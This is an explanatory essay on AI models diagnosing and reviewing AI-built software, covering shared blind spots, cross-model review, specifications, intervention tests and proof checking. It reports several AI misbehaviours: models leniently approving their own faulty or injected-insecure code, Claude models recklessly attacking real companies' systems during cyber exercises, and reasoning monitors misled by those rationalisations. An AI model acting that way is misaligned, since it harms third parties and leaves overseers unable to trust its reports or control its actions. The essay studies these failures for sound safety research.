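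Earlier studies found that language models favour their own output, a tendency called self-preference. People often try to avoid it by using a different model as the judge, but results from Goel and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough if the other model makes the same mistakes. They also compared 130 models and found, like Kim and colleagues, that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, even between models from different developers. They don't claim that similarity causes the favouritism, because they couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

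Self-preference or a shared blind spot could lead an AI to clear faulty code that it had written. A model with a blind spot doesn't recognise the fault, while one with self-preference might recognise it in somebody else's code but be too quick to blame the data or the computing cluster when the code is its own. Goel and colleagues studied the marking of exam answers, so their results don't show how often either happens in diagnosis.

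### From exam questions to diagnosis

Agreement between two models may be more informative when they diagnose a failed training run than when they answer a multiple-choice question. The question gives every model the same short list of wrong answers, usually meant to be tempting, whereas a training run has no such list and two mistaken diagnosticians could easily name different files. But failures can have tempting wrong answers too. Lu and colleagues found that many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong diagnoses blamed the most conspicuous anomaly in the records, and another model might well do the same.

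The more important difference is that a diagnostician can often run an experiment. For nearly every question in the Colombian law test, at least one model gave the right answer, but nothing in the test showed which one was right. If one AI attributes a failure to the loader and another attributes it to the scheduler, an engineer can replace the loader and see whether the failure stops. Shared errors do the most harm when nobody proposes the right cause, or when the diagnosticians agree and nobody thinks an experiment is necessary.

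The exam results are therefore reasonable evidence that different models share many errors, but we can't use them to estimate what percentage of real faults two diagnosticians would both miss. The programming experiment by Ron and colleagues is closer to diagnosis, though it tests only one problem and involves no diagnosing.

### How a mistake comes to be shared

Two sessions of the same model share its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, but they don't notice exactly the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that two reviews by the same model had 52% of their combined findings in common, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Shared weights seem to make reviews only modestly more alike.

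Different models also learn from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues can't measure this overlap directly, but they can compare related models with unrelated ones. On the harder leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement exists without either. Common training data is an obvious explanation, but some of the correlation probably comes from the problems themselves, which mislead people and models alike. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes as one another without having learned from the same huge body of text.

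A diagnostician that continues the builder's conversation also sees the reasoning that led to the fault, and may accept that reasoning again. The evidence for this is weak. When Song moved the review to a fresh session, a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The builder and the diagnostician may also misread the same instructions. In one example from Ron and colleagues, the specification didn't say how to measure a certain angle, and some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used a method that is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gives different answers after rounding, much like the students who compared cosines. This caused fewer failures than the circle mistake, which was a geometry error. Shape of Code notes that people often suggest a common specification as a cause of common mistakes, but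 its author knows of no published study of the question.

Both programming experiments used a detailed specification, and the 1986 specification had already been through a round of corrections. An AI builder may get only a few sentences. If it is told to "halve the learning rate after each pass through the data", the builder might take "the data" to mean each computer's share, when the person meant the whole dataset. A diagnostician that reads the sentence the same way will conclude that the code does what it should. In Reiter's terms, there is nothing to diagnose, because the observation does not contradict the description of the system.

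### Tests written by the builder

AI agents often write tests for their own code, and those tests can share the code's mistakes. Suppose an agent that has confused the two circles writes a test for its function. If it works out the expected answer for three chosen points with the same mistaken geometry, the test will pass, and the test report will look like independent evidence that the function is correct. A diagnostician who trusts the report would then rule out the faulty function.

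A test could avoid this failure if the agent chose three points for which the answer is obvious from a sketch, or copied an example from the specification. A test is most likely to repeat the mistake if the agent gets the expected answer by running the code, because the test then checks only that the program still does what it did before.

The programming experiments show how such a mistake can be found, but they don't measure how often AI-written tests miss AI-written faults. In both, the researchers supplied the million inputs and a separate program to check the answers. Without that program, nobody would have known that the agents' circles were wrong. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier researchers who instead compared two versions of a program and assumed that the output was correct whenever they agreed. That method missed any mistake that both versions made.

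Even good tests can make the remaining faults more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers the debugging of several versions of the same program. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may also become less diverse. If a builder and a diagnostician rely on the same tests, both can miss faults that those tests don't cover. Shared tests can also remove a common mistake from every version at once. To avoid removing such mistakes before their experiment could count them, Knight and Leveson gave each student's program a different set of 200 acceptance tests.

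Some checks don't depend on what the builder understood. In most programming languages, an overflow, where a calculation produces a number too large for the computer to store, can silently give a wrong result. Rust checks for overflows while a program is under development and stops the program with an error if one occurs. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, found that overflows caused about 44% of crashes in AI-written Rust programs, compared with roughly 4% to 6% in C, C++ and Java. The models probably made many of the same mistakes in the other languages, where the programs kept running with the wrong numbers.

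### Evidence that models err differently

Nogueira and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that models have different weaknesses. They collected 86,726 programs that seven models had written for 1,651 programming-contest problems and that had crashed or failed to compile. One common mistake was a missing import, where a program uses part of a standard library without the line that makes it available. Missing imports accounted for 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's C++ compilation errors, 57% of GPT-4.1-mini's and 1% of GPT-oss-120b's.

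Most pairs of models didn't differ significantly in how often each type of compilation error occurred. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini were the exceptions, and GPT-oss-120b would be excellent at checking Gemini's C++ code for missing imports. Java crashes were also fairly similar across models, with attempts to read beyond the end of a list or array accounting for 39% to 50% of them in every model.

You also can't tell from these percentages whether two models fail on the same problems. If two models each make half of their mistakes at the ends of lists, those mistakes might be in the same programs or in completely different ones. Two models with very different percentages could still both fail on the hardest problems. To calculate the covariance in the joint-failure formula, you need each model's result on each problem.

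The study also covers only mistakes that produce an error. A compiler reports a missing import and usually names the line, so even a diagnostician that tends to make the same mistake could fix it. The study left out programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, where a shared misunderstanding does the most damage. The models are fairly old, and they wrote each program without the tools that a current coding agent would use to check it.

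Still, an error message didn't always help a model fix its own mistake. Nogueira and colleagues showed the models their failed programs' error messages and gave them up to two more attempts. For most types of crash, the new program still crashed or failed to compile in about 60% to 75% of cases. The models may have been unable to see their own mistakes, or the problems may just have been hard. No other model tried to repair the same programs, so there is no way to tell which.

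In a more direct test, two models would each build several systems, which would run until they failed naturally. People would establish the causes, and each model would then try to diagnose both sets of failures. If each did worse on its own faults than the other model did, they would have different blind spots, and it would make sense to have them diagnose each other's work. If both missed the same faults, whichever model had made them, a third model might miss them too. The engineers would then need information that none of the models had, perhaps from somebody who remembers what the system was supposed to do.

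## Does a different reviewer or an outside specification help?

An engineer who suspects that the builder and the diagnostician share a blind spot can try several things before looking for someone who remembers what the system was for. The easiest is to ask for a diagnosis in a new session. The engineer could also withhold the builder's account of its work, switch to another model, or write down what the system should do and check the code against that.

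Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from code review, where a reviewer looks for faults before anything has visibly gone wrong. In diagnosis, a fault is already known to exist and there is usually a symptom to start from, so success rates could be quite different.

### A fresh session

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The model rated the same patch in the conversation where it had written it and in a new conversation, where the patch appeared as supplied by the user. The researchers then ran tests to see which patches worked.

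The ratings' AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. It was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. It fell mainly because the models rated their own faulty patches too highly. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that a malicious comment had caused it to write.

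Telling a model in a new conversation that the code was its own made little difference, so the leniency seems to come from the conversation itself. The leniency also largely disappeared when a model rated another model's patches in the same formats, so a company that tests its reviewer on other people's code could miss the problem.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. A fresh session had an uncertain 1.5-point lead over a single review in the original session. It was clearly better than asking the original session to look a second time, scoring 28.6% compared with 21.7% on a combined measure of finding errors and avoiding false alarms.

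One reason for the difference may be that Song's errors were planted in separate sessions. The builder's conversation didn't contain the reasoning that led to them, so starting a fresh session removed little that could mislead the reviewer. Khullar and colleagues used mistakes the models had made themselves, which is closer to an AI diagnosing its own system, although rating a patch is much easier than explaining a failure.

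### What to hold back

A new session doesn't help much if the engineer pastes in the builder's summary, which may claim that the code has passed every check. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested how such claims affect two models that were looking for signs of poor design, such as overlong functions. When told that the code had already passed an automated analysis, the models reported almost no problems. Without that claim, Llama 3.1 had found half of the overlong functions. Newer models may be less affected.

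The original request is different, because it may be the only record of what the person wanted. Song tried withholding it from three reviewers. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, though Song didn't test whether the rises were due to chance. But many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions, which a reviewer can recognise without knowing the request. A diagnostician can't tell that the learning rate halves too often or too rarely unless it knows how often the rate was supposed to halve.

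It therefore makes sense to give the diagnostician the request and the raw measurements, but not the builder's conclusions. Leaving those out can make diagnosis harder when the builder is right. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better at locating bugs in distributed systems when the incident report named the faulty function. An engineer who can run two diagnoses could include the builder's conclusions in only one of them.

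### A second model

Song's main experiment tested whether the second review should come from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models reviewed them in 900 sessions, under ten sets of conditions.

One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts where every session had worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the improvement over two Claude reviews came from using a different model or a more capable one.

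The models still missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors by itself and GPT-5.4 found 64, so if they had failed independently, you would expect about 54 errors to escape both. Both missed the same 65. A further review by Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two more.

A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song attributes about 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

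On the Python code, Claude had the highest combined score of any reviewer, and GPT-5.4's advantage came from the tutorials. This is weak evidence that a builder's own model is the best choice for diagnosing code, because there were only ten pieces of code and, according to Song's logs, Claude had planted the errors. A mistake that Claude can think of planting is less likely to be one it would miss.

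Song worked alone, and some of the records are poor. The files for the Claude reviews don't include the model's raw output. Song excluded one run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results.

The automatic scoring was also crude. It could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the explanation was wrong. It compared keywords with Korean descriptions, which may have lowered Claude's score because many of its reviews were in English. Each headline figure was the highest among the combinations of runs that Song tried for that type of pair. Other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors, and other pairs of Claude reviews as few as 30.0%.

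### When the reviewer can rewrite the code

A second model can also make things worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a complete final program.

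| Builder | Passed without review | Passed after review by Claude | Passed after review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang likens Codex revising Claude's work to a junior engineer rewriting a senior colleague's code, and advises always having a more capable model do the reviewing. The results don't quite support "always", because Codex improved its own programs considerably without help from a stronger model.

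The number of faulty programs also matters. Claude had got only 10 of the 116 programs wrong, so Codex had few to fix and many it could break. It fixed three of the 10 faulty programs (30%) and broke about 12% of the 106 working ones. At those rates, a reviewer fixes more programs than it breaks only if at least 29% of them are faulty. That threshold is uncertain because it depends on just three fixes, but a reviewer has to be more careful about making changes when the builder makes fewer mistakes.

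In one case, Claude had written a working method for finding the median of a moving list of numbers, and Codex replaced it with one that failed the tests. If Codex had only been allowed to report problems, this would have been a false alarm that might have wasted an hour of someone's time, but the working program would have remained.

The distinction matters even more in diagnosis. If a diagnostician reports that the loader sends its signal too early, an engineer can change only the timing and see whether the failure stops. If it rewrites the loader and the scheduler together and the failure stops, the engineer can't tell which was faulty, or whether the rewrite only hid the fault.

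Reviewers that only report can still be wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met a written requirement. The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more mistakes when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Asking for a fix may lead a model to report faults that aren't there.

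Jin and Chen suggest treating the proposed fix as evidence by running the original and revised programs on the same tests. If the original passes and the revision fails, the reviewer was probably wrong. Xiang and colleagues could have avoided many of the 13 broken programs this way, if the tests covered the cases where the new versions failed.

### A newer model

Anthropic has compared an older and a newer reviewer on a real bug. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published in April 2026, explains why some users had found Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had changed the program to clear Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing the reasoning on every turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

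The change had passed several human and automated reviews and the company's tests, and engineers then took more than a week to find the cause. Two other changes were making Claude Code worse around the same time, so the complaints didn't fit a single explanation. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company.

Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the code changes that caused the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the repositories it needed to understand the changes, but Opus 4.6 did not.

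This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model had or how many false alarms it raised. The models also had a much easier job than the engineers, who didn't know which changes to suspect. Access to the right code may have mattered as much as the newer model, since Anthropic responded by making more repositories available to its reviewer.

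Newer models seem to be better debuggers generally, as the rapid improvement on planted machine-learning bugs suggests. But a company that builds with its best model has nothing newer to check the work with until it releases its next model. It could review old code each time a new model arrives, which might find faults that have been there for months, but the newest code would still have to wait for the next model.

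### A specification from outside the code

Anthropic says it could identify the problems because users sent in complaints and specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. The earlier reviewers had lacked this evidence from outside the code that it wasn't doing what people wanted.

Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review is circular without an outside reference. If one model writes a program and another reviews it without a specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. Using a different company's model doesn't supply the missing specification. A similar problem arises in mathematics, where some methods judge a model's written reasoning by whether its steps agree with one another. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this assumes wrong reasoning will look wrong somewhere.

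Zietsman tested the argument on small Python functions with one planted bug in each. Without a specification, Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a wrong leap-year rule, on every attempt. It did less well when the code broke a professional convention. For example, one function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known dates, and Claude classified it as correct every time.

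Another function calculated the fuel an aircraft must keep in reserve. The rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the function swapped the two figures. Claude missed this in all five runs and confidently stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Codex also missed it every time, while Gemini caught it every time. A medical program broke a rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and none of the four reviewers noticed in any of 20 runs.

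Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can check, and these caught every bug. But Zietsman wrote each one to target a known bug, so the result shows only that a specification works if it covers the right case. In the first version of one experiment, the functions came with short descriptions that mentioned the correct convention, and the reviewer simply compared the code with the description. Zietsman had to remove the descriptions to test review without a specification. A sentence or two of documentation may therefore be enough, if somebody who knows the rule writes it.

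In Zietsman's own evidence, Claude found the leap-year bug because it knew the rule for leap years, so the claim that a reviewer checks code only against the code itself is too strong. A model learns many informal specifications in training, but some of them are wrong, as the reserve-fuel example shows. There are also gaps, which will always include rules that a company has never published.

A diagnostician also usually has evidence that a reviewer lacks. A crash, or a training run whose loss never falls, is a sign that something is wrong whatever the specification says. In Reiter's terms, these observations contradict the general expectation that programs should finish and models should learn. An AI can often diagnose a crash without being told much about the program's purpose.

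The argument is much stronger for silent bugs. The fuel calculator would never crash, and nothing in its output would look strange to someone who didn't know the rule. An AI that saw the code and a week of normal logs would have no reason to investigate. To find a fault like this, somebody has to supply the rule or a real result that contradicts the program's answer.

The rule helps only if it comes from somewhere other than the builder's understanding of the task. AI can help write it. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a model drafted test scenarios from written requests in under five minutes, and staff said this often saved a full day of work per feature. But a person still needs to read the scenarios, because they can repeat a misunderstanding just as the builder's own tests can.

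Specifications also have limits. As Zietsman acknowledges, they can be wrong, in which case the checks will confirm the wrong behaviour. Some faults depend on the exact timing of events or on part of a network failing, and may appear only when the system is running. A specification written in ordinary prose also has to be interpreted, and Jin and Chen's models often misjudged the code even when they were given the correct requirement.

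### Hints about known blind spots

If engineers know what kinds of fault an AI tends to miss, they can tell it where to look. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this at IBM, using AI judges that check programs in COBOL, an old language still common in business systems. Experts read the judges' verdicts on 100 faulty programs and listed the faults the judges kept missing. Many were omissions, such as failing to check whether a file had opened properly.

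The researchers turned the list into a simple program that searched code for more than 30 kinds of problem. When it found one, it added a short hint to the judge's instructions. They tried this with four judges on 100 new programs. Without hints, the judges found about 45% to 63% of the errors. With hints, they found 48% to 74.1%, depending on the judge and on how the instructions presented the hints.

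These percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knew the true number of errors. Fandina and colleagues estimated it by counting everything that either the checking program or the unaided judge had found, which leaves out any error that both missed. The hints came from the checking program and were already part of that count, so a judge could raise its score just by repeating them. The hints may still be useful if the judge explains the problems well, but the checking program had already found those errors without an AI.

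The hints may also have had a side effect, because judges who received them found only about 45% to 70% of the errors they had found without them. Fandina and colleagues suspect that the hints drew the judges' attention away from everything else. Some of the loss may be ordinary variation, though. Song's fresh reviews by Claude overlapped by 52%, so each repeated only about two thirds of the other's findings, even though nothing had changed.

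*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found another drawback when it asked models to check written reasoning for missing steps. The models found 31% of the omissions when asked to look for errors in general, and 79% when given a list of error types, with no increase in false alarms. Asking specifically about omissions raised this to 90%, but the models then objected to half of the sound arguments, up from a fifth.

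IBM's experts could write their hints only because they already knew how COBOL programs should work and had studied what the judges missed. In Rasmussen's terms, the experts had turned their knowledge-based reasoning into rules. The judges could apply those rules to new programs but had no hints for kinds of faults the experts had not yet noticed.

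## How can a diagnosis be checked without endless checking?

An engineer who doubts an AI's diagnosis can ask a second AI to check it. But the second AI can also be wrong, so its verdict would need checking too, and so would a third AI's. The engineer can end this verification regress with a check that doesn't depend on another unverified opinion, or stop when the remaining risk of error is small enough to accept.

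### What another checker adds

Suppose an AI diagnostician is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 diagnoses, the checker accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so an accepted diagnosis has an 87.5% chance of being right (63 in 72).

If a second checker has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, it accepts about 57 of the 63 correct diagnoses and about 3 of the 9 wrong ones, which raises confidence to about 95%. A third such checker would raise it to about 98%. The need to check each checker would then be more of a nuisance than a serious problem. The main drawback would be that the checkers reject some correct diagnoses, so only 51 of the original 70 would get past all three.

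A second checker that always agrees with the first accepts the same 72 diagnoses, so confidence stays at 87.5% however many copies you add. Real AI checkers probably fall somewhere in between, because they share some blind spots but not all. Suppose 5 of the 30 wrong diagnoses would fool any checker, and each checker has a 16% chance of accepting each of the other 25. The first checker still accepts 9 wrong diagnoses on average. The second raises confidence to about 91%, but the third and fourth don't raise it any further, because each rejects a tenth of the remaining correct diagnoses while the same 5 wrong ones always pass.

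You also need to know the checker's error rates. If it really accepted 60% of wrong diagnoses, its approval would raise confidence from 70% to only about 78%. To measure the rates, you need a collection of failures with known causes, and you can't have established those causes just by asking a checker.

### Reproducing the failure

Reproducing the failure is often the easiest way to get evidence that doesn't come from a checker. When Claude blamed a debugging flag for crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it could turn the flag on and produce the crash, which anyone could observe without trusting Claude's reasoning.

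Reproducing a failure shows that a set of conditions is enough to cause it, but not which of those conditions matter, since an exact copy of the whole broken system would also reproduce the failure.

A diagnosis is harder to check when the failure comes and goes. If a job fails in one run out of ten, a repair that does nothing will still be followed by ten successful runs 35% of the time. You would need 29 successful runs in a row to bring that below 5%, which is easy if each run takes a minute but infeasible if each takes three weeks.

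### Removing the suspected cause and putting it back

An intervention test changes only the suspected cause. In the example pipeline, where the learning rate halves after 25,000 records instead of 50,000, an engineer could replace the loader and see whether the halving moves to 50,000. The engineer should then put the old loader back and see whether the fault returns, in case something else changed between the two runs.

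Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can get this kind of evidence by reading a transcript, because a transcript doesn't separate the cause of a failure from things that merely happened alongside it. In their example, from a collection of safety tests for AI agents, 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks had reached the agent through a response from an online service. But 84.6% of all the tests had delivered the attack through a service, so the first figure doesn't show that agents are especially easy to attack that way. After adjusting for the kind of attack, the researchers found no clear difference between services and local files.

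*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned the intervention test into a benchmark. Small AI agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds for late deliveries. The benchmark contains 62 runs that failed and would usually fail again. A second model read each run and chose one step to replace and a new action to take there. A program restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue by itself. The program repeated this five times.

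The agent might have succeeded on another attempt anyway, so the program also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same point, as a placebo. This control matters because agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when the researchers replayed randomly chosen steps without correcting anything.

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. The 13 models' scores were too close for the researchers to rank them reliably. In one case, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five with the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, which made the outcome worse. The agent failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the placebo at that step.

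Other systems run similar tests where they can. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has an AI form a theory of why a group of agents failed and test it by changing the run. But it still relies on an AI judge to decide whether the agents made progress and whether they carried out the change. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reruns repaired answers to programming and arithmetic problems, but for web-browsing tasks it has a language model predict whether the repair would have worked. That prediction is itself unverified, so it needs checking too.

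Even a real rerun can mislead if the restored system differs slightly from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it. Some of the environment's tools failed at random, and the saved copies didn't include the state of the random number generator that decided when. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed.

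The restored copies agreed with one another every time, and the task always ended with the same result, so the problem showed up only in a comparison with the original run. Saving the random position fixed it. The experiment involved no AI model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour.

### Why a working repair doesn't prove the diagnosis

Canale and Soulis point out that their score measures whether a correction works, not whether the model found the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, you can rescue the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. Each model must also explain what went wrong, but the benchmark doesn't grade the explanation, so a model can get full marks with a false explanation if its correction works.

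A repair can also hide a symptom, as when an agent makes the scheduler ignore a faulty loader. Or it can bring a score back to normal while some bugs remain, as often happened in BuggyMLE.

A simple intervention test can be misleading or inconclusive when a failure has several causes. If two settings are each enough to make a job run out of memory, turning off only one won't stop the crash, and an engineer who tries each separately could wrongly clear both. Other failures occur only when two parts are combined, such as a loader and a scheduler that use different units of time. Changing either part stops the failure, so the engineer can't tell which one is wrong without knowing which unit the designer intended.

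The test may also fit the repair too closely. An AI might patch the loader so that it sends its signal after exactly 50,000 records, then write a test that uses 50,000 records. The test would pass, but the loader would fail again on a larger dataset.

### Predicting a case nobody has run

The original loader might send its signal after 25,000 records for at least two reasons. It could be skipping every other record, or it could be stopping at a fixed limit. Replacing the loader would stop the failure in either case, so that test wouldn't show which explanation is right.

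Running the old loader on 80,000 records can show whether it skips every other record or has a fixed limit. The signal should come after 40,000 records in the first case and still after 25,000 in the second. The diagnostician should say which result it expects before anyone runs the test.

A successful prediction can support a diagnosis more strongly than several opinions. If a correct diagnosis always predicts the result and a wrong one does so 10% of the time, a successful prediction raises confidence from 70% to about 96%, slightly higher than with two independent checkers in the earlier example. But the prediction has to be one that would be unlikely to come true if a rival diagnosis were correct. "The learning rate will halve early again" doesn't help, because it would come true whichever part was broken.

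A successful prediction still can't rule out a cause that nobody has considered, if that cause would have the same effect. Someone also has to work out what the rival diagnoses predict, and an AI that does this badly could make a weak test look strong.

### When the suspected cause is a belief

Anthropic had to revise a diagnosis after running intervention tests on its own models. In four incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The evidence was that Claude had repeatedly said so in its written reasoning.

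The company then edited what the models could see and reran them from points partway through the incidents. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief that the internet was not real had been the main cause, weakening it should have made more of a difference. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

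The same method supported a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7. That model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A third model stopped its attack in the original run immediately after identifying the target as real, but it continued attacking in most of the reruns. The original outcome may have been luck rather than a reliable response to finding that the target was real. Even a careful reading of the original transcript could not have shown this.

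These tests are also limited, because the researchers could edit the evidence a model saw but could not directly set what it believed. They searched the models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, although newer models showed less of this bias. In one experiment, adding more alignment training reduced it, which may explain part of the improvement.

An AI checker would have had trouble with this case. Anthropic tried some new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated, an explanation Anthropic later rejected.

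### Proofs and the tools behind them

Mathematics has a better way to end the regress. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. The program can be short enough for a person to read in full. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof, or how long it is, because the program doesn't rely on the author's judgement.

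For the example pipeline, an AI might prove that the loader's code, given 50,000 records, always sends its signal after 25,000. This would establish what the code does, but not that the cluster had run that version or that the early signal was a mistake. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, makes a similar point about his own formal proofs, which start from undefined terms. The proofs apply to the real world only if those terms describe it accurately.

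A proof checker also depends on other software. People read its source code, but the computer runs a translation made by another program, called a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed why reading the source isn't enough. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a back door to the Unix login program. It also copied this hidden behavior into any new version of itself that it compiled. Even if he then removed every trace from the source code of both programs, compiling them again would restore the back door.

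Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect you from untrusted tools. He added that the same trick could work in the program that loads other programs or in the hardware's own instructions. An AI system diagnosing a failure has the same problem if it reads correct code but trusts a faulty compiler, test program or log.

Wheeler's answer uses a second compiler from a different origin. In the simplest case, a suspect compiler was supposedly made by compiling its own source code with itself. The check works as follows:

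1. Compile that source code with the second compiler. The result is a new version of the suspect compiler. It won't be identical to the original, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave in the same way.
2. Use the new version to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the two are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source. Hidden code in the suspect compiler would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler had inserted the same code. The method also requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one that contained a deliberate attack.

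Wheeler's check compares two compilers, so it seems open to the problem Knight and Leveson found in N-version programming, where separately written programs often fail together. Wheeler replies that the two compilers have to agree on only one input, the compiler's source code, and that an unrelated compiler is very unlikely to contain the same elaborate attack by accident. He accepts that both could share an ordinary bug, which the comparison might miss.

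Agreement between two AI diagnosticians is much weaker evidence than a bit-for-bit match between two complete compilers. The compilers are extremely unlikely to match by chance, but two AI diagnosticians can easily reach the same tempting wrong answer. A match between compilers doesn't show that the source code is right, and somebody still has to read it. People can read source code much more easily than the compiled version, so reading it is a useful place to end the chain of checks.

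### Debate and human judgement

Another proposal is to have two models defend rival diagnoses in front of a judge and attack each other's arguments. Its supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose.

If one model blames the loader and the other blames the scheduler, a good debate would narrow their disagreement to how many records the loader delivers before its signal. The judge can then settle the question by having someone count them. If the disagreement is about something the judge can't check, such as whether an unusual setting was reasonable for this project, the more persuasive model may win. A diagnosis that wins has survived only the objections its opponent raised, so if both models overlook the real cause, the debate won't reveal it.

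A company could instead decide that a diagnosis is settled when an expert accepts it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how this could go wrong when AI agents do research on making AI safe. The results could look convincing but contain serious errors that both the people and the agents miss, leaving the company confident that it had solved the problem. They argue this could happen even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work, because much of the research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check.

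A person who checks a diagnosis can be wrong, like any other checker, and their error rate may never have been measured. An expert helps most by adding information that the models lack, such as what the system was for.

### Ten failures reduced without a diagnosis

It may sometimes be possible to fix a problem without knowing its cause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick.

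For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed ways to train a small model, and tried them. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and improve on the best methods for up to 48 hours.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in nearly every comparison. Human researchers' ideas scored lower, but each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

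None of these measurements required the agents to know why a model misbehaved. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on examples of its own answers in which it hadn't given in to the user, which might work whatever had caused the sycophancy. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A monitor checked that the paper matched the code. But the experiments tested whether the method worked, and it could have worked for reasons other than the ones the agent gave.

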